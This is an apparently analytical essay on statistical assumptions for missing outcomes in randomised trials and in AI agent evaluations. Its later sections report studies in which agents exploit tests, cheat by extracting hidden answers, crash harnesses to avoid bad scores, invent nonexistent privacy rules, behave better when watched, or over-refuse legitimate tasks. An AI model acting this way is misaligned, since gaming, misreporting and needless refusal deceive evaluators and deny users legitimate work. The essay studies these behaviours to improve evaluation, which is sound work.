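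Depending on the subgroup, 20% to 27% of winners did not use their scholarship, and 6% to 10% of losers went to a private school anyway. Between 18% and 27% of children did not take the tests a year later. For most of the application periods, 80% of winners took them, compared with 73% of the other children.

Some lottery losers attended private schools, so the children included always-takers as well as compliers and never-takers. Barnard and colleagues applied compound exclusion to both always-takers and never-takers, but considered it less convincing for always-takers. A family that would pay for private school regardless might use an extra $1,400 to choose a different school or to buy something else that helped the child. They expected this to do little harm because always-takers made up only about 9% of the children.

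The clearest benefit was in mathematics, among children from schools with below-median scores. Winning a scholarship raised their national percentile rank by 3.2 points on average (95% interval 1.0 to 5.4). The complier effect, which the team interpreted as the effect of attending a private school, was 4.7 points (1.4 to 7.9). The interval for reading included zero.

An earlier method, which ignored compliance and adjusted for missing tests by weighting, gave some implausible results. For fourth-graders from higher-scoring schools, it estimated that winning the lottery raised reading scores by 27.9 percentile points. The new estimate was 1.8, with an interval from −4.1 to 7.6. Latent ignorability does not account for all of this difference, because the earlier method also discarded children without a pre-lottery test score, whereas the new model kept them and shared information between grades.

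The fitted model supported the idea that dropping depends on type. Never-takers were the least likely to take the final tests, followed by compliers in public schools, compliers in private schools and always-takers. But the model used compound exclusion to separate the types, so this ordering is not independent evidence for the assumptions.

### Breast self-examination and family activities

The trial that Mealli and colleagues reanalysed shows how much the completion assumption can matter. It compared 330 women invited to a course on breast self-examination with 327 who received only a leaflet. Among the women who answered the final questionnaire a year later, 89.7% of those who had attended the course practised self-examination, compared with 47.5% of those who were invited but did not attend and 79.6% of the leaflet group.

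Mealli and colleagues estimated the complier effect without using background information, and got −10.3 points under missing at random, −1.2 under response exclusion and −8.1 under stable complier response. They found it hard to believe that a course in self-examination would make women much less likely to practise it, so they counted the −10.3 estimate against missing at random.

If attenders and non-attenders in the control group were equally likely to respond, the subtraction used for the invented test also gives an impossible result here, with about 106% of control compliers practising self-examination. The published −10.3 points comes from capping that rate at 100%. The excess could be due to chance, since only about 59 non-attenders answered the questionnaire, but it is still a better reason to doubt the assumptions than a disappointing result is.

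Mealli and colleagues also examined the completion rates that each assumption implied. Under response exclusion, 92% of compliers would have answered the questionnaire if sent only the leaflet, but 80% did so after being invited to the course. The team thought it unlikely that a short course had put women off answering. Under stable complier response, 55% of never-takers would have answered if they had not been invited, compared with the 40% who answered after declining the invitation. This drop seemed more natural, because someone who has just turned down a course may also ignore the questionnaire that follows, so the team preferred stable complier response.

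If evaluators choose assumptions by their results, those who hope that an intervention works may pick the ones that favor it. It is safer to judge assumptions by the completion rates they imply, because those rates involve no outcomes. In the invented test, response exclusion implies that 87% of compliers finish without the policy and 95% with it, which would make sense if guidance keeps agents from stalling.

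Jo and colleagues applied the same assumptions to a school programme that asked parents to complete 66 learning activities with their children. They counted families as compliers if they reported at least 45 activities, which 47% did. The outcome was shy behaviour, which a teacher rated from 1 to 6. The table compares their estimates with those from the self-examination trial and the Baltimore Experience Corps trial of volunteering by older adults. All the estimates are adjusted for background information.

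| Assumption about completion | Practising self-examination | Shy behaviour | Sense of contributing to others' lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | −11.1 percentage points | −0.55 | +0.20 |
| Response exclusion | +1.1 percentage points | −0.59 | +0.19 |
| Stable complier response | +2.4 percentage points | −0.48 | +0.18 |

In the self-examination trial, adjusting for background information moved the estimate under stable complier response from −8.1 to +2.4 points, a larger change than most of the differences between estimates made under different assumptions. The standard errors are about five points, so neither latent ignorability estimate is distinguishable from zero.

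For shy behaviour, where a negative number is an improvement, stable complier response gives the smallest effect and response exclusion gives the largest. In the invented test, stable complier response gives the largest. The completion rates and the fitted model explain the different order. Stable complier response again implies the largest share of compliers' children among the control children with a recorded outcome, but here those children were the shyer group without the programme. A larger share therefore lowers the estimate of how shy they would have been without the programme, which makes the estimated improvement smaller. Response exclusion implies the smallest share, which raises that estimate and makes the improvement larger.

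### The Baltimore Experience Corps trial

In the Experience Corps trial, high participants had far fewer missing outcomes than low participants or the control group. Nguyen and colleagues counted people as compliers if they volunteered for at least 730 hours over two years. The outcome was how much participants felt they were contributing to other people's lives, on a scale from 1 to 6.

By the same arithmetic as before, and ignoring background information, response exclusion implies that about 76% of would-be high participants in the control group responded, while stable complier response implies 90%. Despite this considerable difference, the complier effects are almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.18, which suggests that low participants' scores were close to the control average. The precision differs more, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.74 under the near-stable version of response exclusion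 and from 0.04 to 0.33 under the near-stable version of stable complier response.

The assumption about outcomes had more influence. Principal ignorability gives an effect of 0.15 on compliers and 0.07 on low participants, whereas outcome exclusion fixes the effect on low participants at zero. When Nguyen and colleagues let the two types' outcomes in the control group differ by up to half a standard deviation in either direction, the complier effect ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Outcome exclusion is doubtful in this trial because someone who volunteered in a school for 700 hours counts as a low participant, and that much volunteering could well change how a person feels.

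None of these estimates covers everyone who entered the trial. The analysis left out 68 of the 352 people assigned to volunteer, because they had withdrawn or the programme had excluded them after randomisation, and 11 of the 350 controls, because they had joined the programme anyway. The missing-outcome rates do not count these 79 people. Latent ignorability does not correct for their absence either, because Nguyen and colleagues applied it only to those who remained.

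## Whether latent ignorability is weaker than missing at random

Analysts who adopt latent ignorability need an extra assumption about completion. They usually accept the extra assumption because latent ignorability seems to assume less than missing at random about why outcomes are missing. It requires dropped and finished control runs to be alike only within each compliance type.

Peng and colleagues thought that people who decline a treatment might also be less likely to provide an outcome, whichever arm they are in. Nguyen and colleagues called latent ignorability a relaxation of missing at random, which is partly why they preferred the name "latent missing at random". DiazOrdaz and Carpenter (2018), in *Local average treatment effects estimation via substantive model compatible multiple imputation*, considered it important to condition on compliance type before assuming that missingness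 is independent of the outcome.

But comparing runs within narrower groups can create an association between whether a run is dropped and how the model behaves, as well as remove one. Nguyen uses causal graphs to work out when each happens.

### Compliance type in a causal graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In Nguyen's graph, assignment and compliance type together determine uptake. No other arrow leaves compliance type, because it is only a pair of potential values, S(1) and S(0). In a control run, S(1) describes something that never happened, so there is no reason to think it influenced what the agent did.

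Compliance type can still be associated with behaviour. Agents that would open the policy may be safer even without it, but on Nguyen's account this must be because something else, such as a cautious start to the run, affects both compliance type and behaviour. Any association between compliance type and finishing the run in the control arm also comes from shared causes.

Suppose one hidden cause affects type and finishing, and a second, independent hidden cause affects type and the outcome. Finishing and outcome are then independent in the control arm as a whole. Among runs of the same type, however, the two causes are correlated, because knowing one of them and the type gives information about the other. Finishing and outcome are therefore correlated among those runs too.

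In the assigned arm, a run's uptake shows its type, and opening the policy may affect both finishing and behaviour. Adding arrows from uptake to finishing and to the outcome turns the M into what statisticians call a butterfly. The analyst has to condition on uptake to remove its influence on both, but doing so makes the hidden causes correlated, so neither missing at random nor latent ignorability holds.

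### An example with two hidden causes

Imagine that an office agent would open the policy only if the file service is fast and the run opens cautiously. The service is fast in 80% of runs, and 75% of runs open cautiously, independently of the service. Compliers therefore make up 60% of runs. A control run finishes 90% of the time with a fast service and 40% of the time with a slow one. The agent takes a prohibited action in 20% of runs with a cautious opening and 60% of the others. On average, 1,000 control runs would divide as follows:

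| Compliance type | Finished | Unsafe, among finished | Dropped | Unsafe, among dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers (600) | 540 | 108 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Never-takers (400) | 260 | 132 (51%) | 140 | 48 (34%) |
| All control runs (1,000) | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |

The finished runs in the bottom row match the control arm of the invented test. Never-takers have a higher unsafe rate than compliers and drop more often, which is the usual reason for preferring latent ignorability. But dropped and finished runs have the same unsafe rate overall, so missing at random holds in this arm.

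Latent ignorability fails among the never-takers. A never-taker with a fast service must have opened incautiously, or it would have been a complier. Most finished never-takers had a fast service, so a large share of them opened incautiously. The hidden causes in this example are deliberately strong, and Nguyen expects that a butterfly usually creates less dependence than a direct common cause.

Nguyen compared several models with different hidden causes. Latent ignorability and missing at random differed only in the M-shaped model of the control arm, where missing at random held and latent ignorability did not.

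This advantage is limited to the control arm, because the hidden causes that form an M there form a butterfly in the assigned arm, where both assumptions fail. Over both arms together, the two assumptions hold in the same models. The stronger practical argument for missing at random is that it needs no further assumption about completion. Nguyen recommends using it where it is plausible, and otherwise using standard methods for outcomes that are not missing at random.

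### Four conditions for missing at random

Nguyen gives four conditions that together ensure outcomes are missing at random. The breast self-examination trial, in which some women did not return the final questionnaire, can illustrate how each might fail.

1. **The outcome does not affect whether it is recorded.** This would fail if women who did not examine themselves were embarrassed to return the questionnaire.
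2. **No unobserved cause affects both the outcome and whether it is recorded.** Huber (2021), in *On the Plausibility of the Latent Ignorability Assumption*, suggests that interest in preventing cancer could lead women both to examine themselves and to respond.
3. **There is no butterfly around a covariate.** A family history of cancer might increase a woman's knowledge of the disease and make her more likely to examine herself, while ease with written material might increase her knowledge and make her more likely to respond. Adjusting for knowledge would then make family history and ease with written material correlated.
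4. **There is no butterfly around uptake.** Worry about cancer might lead women to attend the course and examine themselves, while free time might let them attend and respond.

The fourth condition holds automatically in a control arm without access to the intervention, because uptake doesn't vary there. The second condition applies to common causes that arise before or after uptake.

Nguyen considers the first failure the most serious, because repairing it requires measuring a variable that lies between the outcome and its missingness, and there may be no such variable. A butterfly structure is easier to repair, since removing either wing is enough.

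### Auxiliary variables

Analysts record an auxiliary variable to help account for missing outcomes, although it is not part of the main analysis. In the file-service example, evaluators could log the service's speed and compare only runs with the same speed. Never-takers with a fast service all opened incautiously, whether or not they finished. With a slow service, caution is unrelated to finishing. Logging the speed would therefore make latent ignorability hold in the control arm and remove the butterfly in the assigned arm.

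An auxiliary variable can be the common cause itself or a variable on the path from that cause to one of its effects, provided that it blocks the path. Nguyen advises researchers to think about the causes of uptake, outcomes and missingness when they design a study, while they can still collect the necessary data. Including every available variable is not a safe substitute, because an auxiliary variable can be the centre of a new butterfly, which a fifth condition rules out.

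With W standing for the auxiliary variables, missing at random gives

E[Y | X, Z = z] = E{ E[Y | X, W, Z = z, S, R = 1] | X, Z = z }

The inner average is the unsafe rate among finished runs with the same covariates, auxiliary variables and uptake. The outer average applies those rates to all runs in the arm, including dropped ones, so evaluators need to know W for dropped runs too. Without covariates or auxiliary variables, the invented test gives 22.0% for the assigned arm and 30.0% for the control arm. The difference is −8.0 points, the same as the earlier estimate.

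### When compliance type captures the common cause

Nguyen's graphs omit an important exception. Latent ignorability can hold where missing at random fails if compliance type captures everything that connects dropping with behaviour. In a separate critique, Huber says this requires type to be a "sufficient statistic" and doubts that the requirement is often met. In the school voucher trial, compliers who took the final test would need the same ability and motivation as those who missed it, apart from differences that the covariates explain. Huber also shows that latent ignorability would be impossible if a single trait determined uptake, response and the outcome, with cut-offs for uptake and response, because compliers who responded and those who did not would be on opposite sides of a cut-off.

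An AI evaluation could still meet the requirement. For example, a provider might silently send 60% of runs to version A of a model, which always opens the policy when it can, and the rest to version B, which never does. If the versions finish and break rules at different rates, but within each version whether a run finishes is unrelated to whether it breaks rules, latent ignorability holds because compliance type identifies the version. With the completion and unsafe rates obtained under response exclusion for the invented test, 34% of the dropped control runs would be unsafe, compared with 30% of the finished ones, so missing at random fails. The graphs do not capture this case because their arrows show which variables affect others, but not that a hidden cause and a compliance type coincide exactly.

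The match between type and version is more likely to be approximate than exact. If version A would open the policy in 90% of runs and version B in 15%, compliers still make up 60% of runs, but each type now contains both versions. Dropped and finished control runs differ by less than 2 points within each type, compared with nearly 4 points overall. Latent ignorability is therefore closer to true than missing at random, though neither holds exactly.

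Nguyen's conclusion that conditioning on type is not needed even to reduce the dependence is therefore too strong. The benefit may still be too small to justify the extra assumption about completion, since changing that assumption moved the complier effect by up to 2.7 points in the invented test. If evaluators could log the version, outcomes would be missing at random given the version, and they would need neither latent ignorability nor a completion assumption.

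Huber's estimate of the effect of Job Corps training on women's weekly wages differed little between the two assumptions. Training raised wages by an estimated 0.12 on a logarithmic scale (roughly 13%) under latent ignorability and 0.16 (roughly 17%) under missing at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. Wages were unavailable for 1,083 of the 4,765 women because they did not report working, so many of them may have had no wage to measure.

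### Two meanings of "missing at random"

There seems to be no published reply to Nguyen's argument. The argument contradicts the earlier description of latent ignorability as a relaxation of missing at random, and Nguyen acknowledges having used the assumption in that earlier work. The two differ because Nguyen had not noticed before that an assumption about missingness only has to recover outcomes given the observed variables. The formulas in the earlier paper remain correct, because they show what follows if latent ignorability is true.

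Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Peng and colleagues treat the compliance type of a control participant as another missing value, so their version of missing at random requires missingness to be independent of both outcome and type:

R ⊥ (Y, C) | X, Z = 0

This implies latent ignorability, which is therefore the weaker of the two. Nguyen's version requires only

R ⊥ Y | X, Z = 0

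Latent ignorability neither implies this condition nor follows from it. In the file-service example, 10% of compliers and 35% of never-takers drop, so the first version fails while the second holds. Evaluators need only the second to estimate the control arm's unsafe rate, so a difference in dropping rates between types is not, by itself, a reason to abandon missing at random.

### Letting the outcome affect whether it is recorded

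Missing at random and latent ignorability both fail if an outcome affects its own chance of being recorded. *Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Effects in Randomized Trials* (Chen, Geng and Zhou, 2007) showed that a point estimate may still be possible in that case. It also found that the assumed missing-data mechanism had an important effect on the estimate for compliers.

*Semiparametric Inference of the Complier Average Causal Effect* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2014) describes one such mechanism, in which missingness depends only on the outcome. For example, patients in poor health might leave a trial more often, but two patients with the same health would be equally likely to leave, whatever their assignment, uptake or compliance type.

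Applied to the invented test, this means that the same share of unsafe runs, q₁, finishes in both arms, and likewise the same share of safe runs, q₀. Dividing the finished runs of each kind by their completion rate gives the total number of that kind, so the evaluators have one equation for each arm:

Assigned: 169/q₁ + 681/q₀ = 1,000

Control: 240/q₁ + 560/q₀ = 1,000

Solving the equations gives finishing rates of 57% for unsafe runs and 97% for safe runs. The unsafe rates are then 29.7% in the assigned arm and 42.2% in the control arm, so the intention-to-treat effect is −12.5 points. With outcome exclusion, the complier effect is −20.8 points, compared with −14.6 under latent ignorability and compound exclusion. The equations determine q₁ and q₀ separately only because the ratio of unsafe to safe runs among the finished runs differs between the arms.

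This solution does not fit the uptake data. It implies that the agent consulted the policy in about 630 assigned runs and did not in 370, but the logs record 600 and 400. The case most favourable to the assumption is that every safe run finished and every dropped run was unsafe. Even then, 66% of unsafe runs would have finished if the agent consulted the policy (57 of 87), compared with 48% if it did not (112 of 232). The gap is nearly three standard errors, so whether a run finished probably depended on more than its outcome.

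Continuous outcomes need a further assumption. Chen and colleagues do not specify how missingness varies with the outcome, but they assume that outcomes follow a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal and gamma distributions. They also assume compound exclusion. They then compare how many recorded outcomes of the same value came from each combination of assignment and uptake. These outcomes all had the same chance of being recorded, so that chance cancels out. Data generally cannot confirm the choice of distribution, and Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the method does not produce a unique answer.

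*Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding from Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Zheng, 2023) lets uptake affect missingness as well. It uses assignment as a shadow variable, which is a variable associated with the outcome but unrelated to missingness once the analyst accounts for outcome and uptake. This approach does not suit the invented test, because only assigned runs consulted the policy. Assignment doesn't vary among the runs that did, so evaluators cannot use it to learn how those runs' outcomes affected completion. They would need some control runs with access to the policy, or another shadow variable. *Self-separated and self-connected models for mediator and outcome missingness in mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Nabi and colleagues, 2024) also relies on shadow variables when a variable can affect its own missingness.

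A second outcome can sometimes supply the missing information. Luo and Geng consider two yes-or-no outcomes in *Discussion on "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"*, each of which may affect its own chance of being recorded. If the outcomes are associated and neither affects whether the other is recorded, analysts can recover the full distribution. For an office agent, the outcomes might be whether it broke a rule and whether it completed the task. But if a crash always destroyed both scores, there would be no runs in which one score could help explain the loss of the other.

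Zuo, Ding and Yang (2026), in *Identifiability of the Instrumental Variable Model with the Treatment and Outcome Missing*, searched exhaustively for missingness mechanisms that allow a point estimate of the complier effect without auxiliary information. Because data usually cannot establish the true mechanism, they recommend estimating the effect under several plausible ones. For the invented test, the estimates would range from −13.3 points under missing at random to −20.8 points if dropping depended only on the outcome, although the uptake data are evidence against the −20.8 estimate.

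## Whether the assumptions hold for dropped evaluation runs

The estimates for the invented test differ widely, so evaluators need reasons to prefer one set of assumptions to another. The complier effect of −14.6 points depends on latent ignorability, response exclusion and outcome exclusion. Knowing why runs are dropped can make each of these assumptions more or less believable.

Latent ignorability concerns what the dropped runs would have done. Under response exclusion, 30 assigned compliers and about 80 control compliers dropped, out of 600 in each arm. Let a be the share of the 30 that would have been unsafe, and b the share of the 80. Adding these runs to the 57 and 128 unsafe compliers already counted gives, in percentage points,

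complier effect = −11.8 + 5a − 13.3b

Latent ignorability sets a to 10.0% and b to 24.6%, the rates among finished compliers in each arm, which gives −14.6. The formula omits the never-takers' dropped runs because compound exclusion makes the effect on never-takers zero, whatever the outcomes of those runs would have been. The values of a and b depend on what ended the runs.

### Failures before the agent acts

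An outage that stops a run before the model produces any output cannot depend on what the agent would have done. If outages are equally likely in both arms and on all tasks, the runs they stop are a random sample. Latent ignorability then holds, but outcomes are also missing at random, so evaluators don't need compliance types to fill them in. Järviniemi and colleagues inferred this pattern for most of the failures in their propensity study.

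Early outages can cause runs to be classified as the wrong type. If a run ends before the agent can open anything, the log shows no consultation, and the run is counted as a never-taker even if the agent would have consulted the policy. Suppose all 120 dropped runs in the "assigned and not consulted" group ended this way, and outages stopped as many control runs. Compliers would then make up 68% of runs (600 of the 880 that got under way) instead of 60%. The complier effect would stay at −14.6 points, because the subtraction uses only finished never-takers, but the intention-to-treat effect would be −10.0 points instead of −8.8. The calculations below assume that the agent had already chosen whether to consult the policy when the run dropped.

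A failure reported as a technical error can still be related to what the agent would have decided. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where agents run companies in a simulated supply chain, some calls to two models failed, and the software at first recorded these failures as rule violations by the agent. GPT-6 Luna's calls had exceeded the account's limit of 20 requests per minute, and the failures disappeared once the software stayed within the limit. A DeepSeek model kept failing, and in seven calls it spent its entire allowance of 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. A limit on requests has little to do with what an agent would have decided, but a model that reasons until it runs out of tokens may well be finding the decision hard.

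Even provider failures can affect successful and unsuccessful runs unequally. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could improve the software that runs them. Of 105 extra attempts, 49 had an explicit infrastructure cause, such as a provider timeout, and 45 had stopped without recording a reason. In a check on the results, the researchers left out the seven series of software versions whose key scores these problems had affected. Seven is a small number, but all of them had shown improvement, so a comparison without them would have understated the gain.

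Provider filters can also block a request before the agent acts. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 107 biology tasks. Some tasks came from published research, and others hid a hazard in an attached file. For most combinations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model declined only 4%. Across the combinations, total refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. The two rates were closely correlated (r = 0.91), which suggests that the filters responded to the wording of the request rather than the danger behind it.

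If a filter uses only the prompt, whether it blocks a run depends on the task and the assignment, both of which evaluators know. Within a task and arm, the blocked runs should therefore resemble the others. However, if the filter blocks every run of a task, evaluators have no finished runs of that task from which to estimate the missing outcomes, even if they assume latent ignorability or missing at random.

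### Time limits and long runs

Latent ignorability fails if, among runs of the same type, longer runs are more likely both to reach a limit and to involve a prohibited action. Several experiments have found more misbehaviour in longer or larger pieces of work.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studied agents that negotiate on a user's behalf. Misaligned behaviour became more common as negotiations took more turns, whether or not the user was present. It was also 2.9 points more common with a user present, and longer negotiations accounted for about a third of that gap. *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents did more reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting the test instead of doing the work, when they had to write larger programs.

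In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting a weakness in the test. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply in chains of five. Length may not be the cause, because the fifth task was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself. Thaman also compared standard tasks with harder versions, in which an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, with OpenAI's o3 going from 11.8% to 19.6%. The harder versions also had tighter time and memory budgets, so the tasks that led to more exploits also left agents less room to finish. The models are old, but nothing about this mechanism is specific to them.

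Most of this evidence compares different tasks, but latent ignorability allows analysts to compare runs within a task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which followed three models through 20 long sequences of games each, is more relevant to that comparison. The models often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they almost always cheated again. If a time limit had ended a sequence early, the transcript might have looked honest even though the agent would have cheated later.

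The damage to the estimate can be modest even when the link is strong. Suppose that the 600 control compliers consist of equal numbers of short and long runs:

| Control compliers | Finished | Unsafe, among finished | Dropped | Would have been unsafe, among dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs (300) | 290 | 29 (10%) | 10 | 1 |
| Long runs (300) | 230 | 99 (43%) | 70 | 30 |
| All (600) | 520 | 128 (25%) | 80 | 31 (39%) |

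The true unsafe rate among control compliers is then 159/600 = 26.5%, compared with the estimate of 24.6%. If latent ignorability still holds in the assigned arm, the complier effect is −16.5 points. The estimate is off by only about 2 points, even though long runs are four times as likely to be unsafe as short ones and seven times as likely to be dropped.

### Prohibited actions that end the run

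The violation is more direct when the prohibited action itself stops the run. Thaman's benchmark has a category for this, denial of evaluation, in which an agent avoids a bad score by causing a timeout, crashing the harness, filling the memory or disk, or producing output designed to break the grader. Thaman does not report how often this happened, but two other categories made up 55% of the exploits, so denial of evaluation and the three remaining categories together made up at most 45%.

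The benchmark could still count such attempts because it classified each run from a complete command log, separately from the task score. An evaluation that scores only finished runs would lose them. The loss could be accidental, for example if a forbidden refund crashed the simulated workplace.

If every dropped complier in the invented test had taken a prohibited action, a and b would both be 1, and the true complier effect would be −20.2 points, compared with the estimate of −14.6. The estimate would understate the policy's effect because the policy would have prevented many of the actions that crashed control runs.

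### Refusals and inactive runs

Refusals logged as errors have the opposite effect. An agent that declines to handle a refund does nothing prohibited, so if every dropped complier had refused, a and b would both be 0 and the complier effect would be −11.8 points. Evaluators would see the same table in both cases, so the method would return −14.6 each time.

The confidence interval around the estimate includes both −20.2 and −11.8, but the interval from a larger test could exclude whichever of the two was the true effect. The effect could also lie outside the range between these two values if the dropped compliers in the two arms had behaved differently.

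*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents cheated on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 20.8% of 178 runs, but 99 of those runs produced no experiments. Dropping them raises the rate to 46.8%. Both percentages correspond to 37 runs, so all the cheating took place in the 79 active runs. Both rates are correct, but a comparison between two arms would be misleading if the intervention changed how often the agent did nothing.

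Some evaluators deliberately exclude refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) keeps a refusal in the denominator when refusing is the right response, and excludes it when scoring requires comparing an answer with a reference. It also considers only coherent responses. These rules are sensible for describing how a model answers when it answers. But they make inclusion depend on the response, so analysts cannot assume that the excluded responses resemble the rest.

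An apparent refusal may also be a technical failure. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave agents tools that appeared to work but returned empty or damaged data. Sometimes an agent told the user that privacy rules prevented it from retrieving a record, although no such rules existed. Evaluators who rely on the agent's final message to sort dropped runs into outages and refusals will count some of these failures as refusals.

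### Exclusion after judging

When a judge or researcher decides which runs to exclude, the decision may depend directly on the outcome. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if the agent took at least one action that violated the criteria. It drops a run from the denominator if the judge cannot resolve a question about the run and has found no violation, but keeps a run with one clear violation even if other questions remain unresolved.

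This rule raises the reported unsafe rate if the unresolved runs were safe. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are unsafe and the judge cannot resolve a tenth of the 800 safe ones. The reported rate is then 200/920 = 21.7% instead of 20.0%. If the other arm has 100 unsafe runs out of 1,000 and a tenth of its safe runs are also unresolved, the reported difference is about 11 points instead of 10. The error is small here but would grow if one arm produced more ambiguous transcripts. The researchers sensibly track how many runs they could evaluate in each condition.

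Runs in which the agent cheats can matter far more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Latent ignorability could not justify discarding these runs and estimating their outcomes from the honest ones, because honest runs are a poor guide to how a cheating run should be scored.

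### Whether the policy text changes completion

Response exclusion fails if the policy tool changes how often never-takers finish. The tool's description and the instruction to use it take up some of the context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. An agent might also spend time searching for the policy without ever opening it.

Suppose that never-takers finish 85% of the time as control runs and 70% when assigned. Keeping latent ignorability and outcome exclusion, the calculation changes as follows:

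1. The control arm contains 340 finished never-takers instead of 280, and 136 of them are unsafe.
2. The other 460 finished control runs are compliers, and 104 of them are unsafe.
3. The unsafe rate among control compliers is 104/460 = 22.6%, so the complier effect is −12.6 points.

This scenario is rather odd because only 77% of compliers would finish without the policy, a lower share than among never-takers, but 95% would finish with it. A smaller violation seems more plausible. If 75% of never-takers finish in the control arm, the complier effect is −14.0 points, close to the original estimate.

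In real experiments, a sentence or two in the prompt can greatly affect how many runs are completed. Singh repeated the test of broken tools with an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions to research and sometimes added a suggested answer or a request to state a hypothesis first. The table gives the number of usable runs in each case.

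| Model | Text added to the prompt | Usable runs without it | Usable runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A wrong answer, suggested by the user | 137 of 200 | 169 of 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | A correct answer, suggested by the user | 137 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | A request to state a hypothesis before searching | 137 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | An instruction about privacy and security | 96 of 120 | 75 of 120 |
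| Llama 3.1 8B | An instruction about privacy and security | 63 of 120 | 65 of 120 |
| GPT-4o | An instruction about privacy and security | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| GPT-4o mini | An instruction about privacy and security | 117 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Fable 5's unusable runs were empty responses. Xiao and Yu suspected that the empty responses might be related to how often the model hedged, which would also violate latent ignorability, and they excluded Fable 5 from this comparison. The other nine models each lost at most two of their 200 runs, whether they were given no suggestion or a wrong one.

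In Singh's experiment, among runs without the safety instruction, most of those lost had reached the step limit, often because a Llama model kept retrying a tool that had returned an unfamiliar error code. The fall from 96 to 75 for Llama 3.3 70B is about three standard errors if the runs are independent. The instruction also changed how agents explained the failures. Agents invented privacy or policy reasons in 1 of 396 usable runs without it and 15 of 380 with it.

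In both experiments, every agent received the added text and had nothing further to open. The experiments therefore don't isolate never-takers, but they come fairly close to the situation of a never-taker, who sees the instruction but not the policy. They also suggest that the problem depends on the model. Most of the models finished about as often with the added text as without it, but an evaluator can't assume that a short instruction is harmless.

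Running out of context is a less likely explanation in the invented test, because a never-taker doesn't load the policy document and so its context grows by only a few lines. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' performance fell sharply at around 100,000 tokens and that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as context grew. That finding matters more for an intervention that puts a long policy straight into the prompt.

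The time an intervention takes is a more plausible route. *Benchmarks as Software* compared two harnesses running the same OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench. The choice of harness changed GPT 5.4's accuracy by about 20 points, but extending the time limit by up to 32 times removed most of the gap, because the slower harness had been running out of time more often. An intervention that adds a search or a review before each action could also cause more timeouts, even in runs where the agent never reads the policy.

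### Whether mentioning a policy changes behaviour

Unlike a patient in a double-blind trial, the office agent reads its assignment in the prompt, and instructions can strongly influence prohibited behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that telling models not to act in ways humans would disapprove of had one of the largest effects among their 12 features. Instructions about whether to act independently also had a large effect, and both mattered for weaker and stronger models. The office agent's instruction is milder, since it is only to look something up. But in the propensity study, even adding unrelated content to the setting increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, with almost no effect on Google's.

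*BAITBENCH* reports that a prompt alone, one that drew attention to valid methods, reduced cheating by 6.2 points (confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). If the mention of a policy had the same effect on never-takers in the invented test, their unsafe rate would have been 46.2% without it. More of the unsafe control runs would then belong to never-takers and fewer to compliers, so the complier effect would be −11.3 points instead of −14.6. Each point of effect on never-takers changes the complier effect by 280/520, or about half a point. The mention would have to lower the never-takers' unsafe rate by 27 points to account for the whole estimate.

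The consequences are worse for a developer who wants to know the effect of reading the policy, because compliers see the instruction too. If the instruction also lowered their unsafe rate by 6.2 points, reading the policy would account for only about 5 of the 11.3 points.

The instruction to check the compliance policy might also suggest to the agent that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning, where they had access to it, and found them most often in the Claude 4.5 models. They also varied the label that models were told to put around their reasoning. The label "scratchpad reasoning", which is common in published alignment tests, had a small effect on the most capable group of models. The instruction could be a similar clue. If it makes agents behave better only because they suspect a test, the estimated benefit may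 not carry over to ordinary use.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

Trials with people have the same problems, but a person's habits are steadier than a model's behaviour from one run to the next. In August 2025, METR began a study of how AI tools affect the speed of experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI.

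Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Completion therefore depended on assignment. This can be consistent with response exclusion, which applies only to people whose use of AI would be the same either way. Compound exclusion allows completion to change for compliers, the developers who use AI when allowed and go without it when told to. But the change in completion contradicts stable complier response, the alternative assumption that compliers finish equally often in both arms.

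Latent ignorability is also doubtful here, because it would require the abandoned tasks to resemble the completed ones. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. If developers abandoned assigned tasks for the same reason, the missing times would have been unusually long. The developer who completed nothing without AI has no finished tasks in that condition to represent the missing ones.

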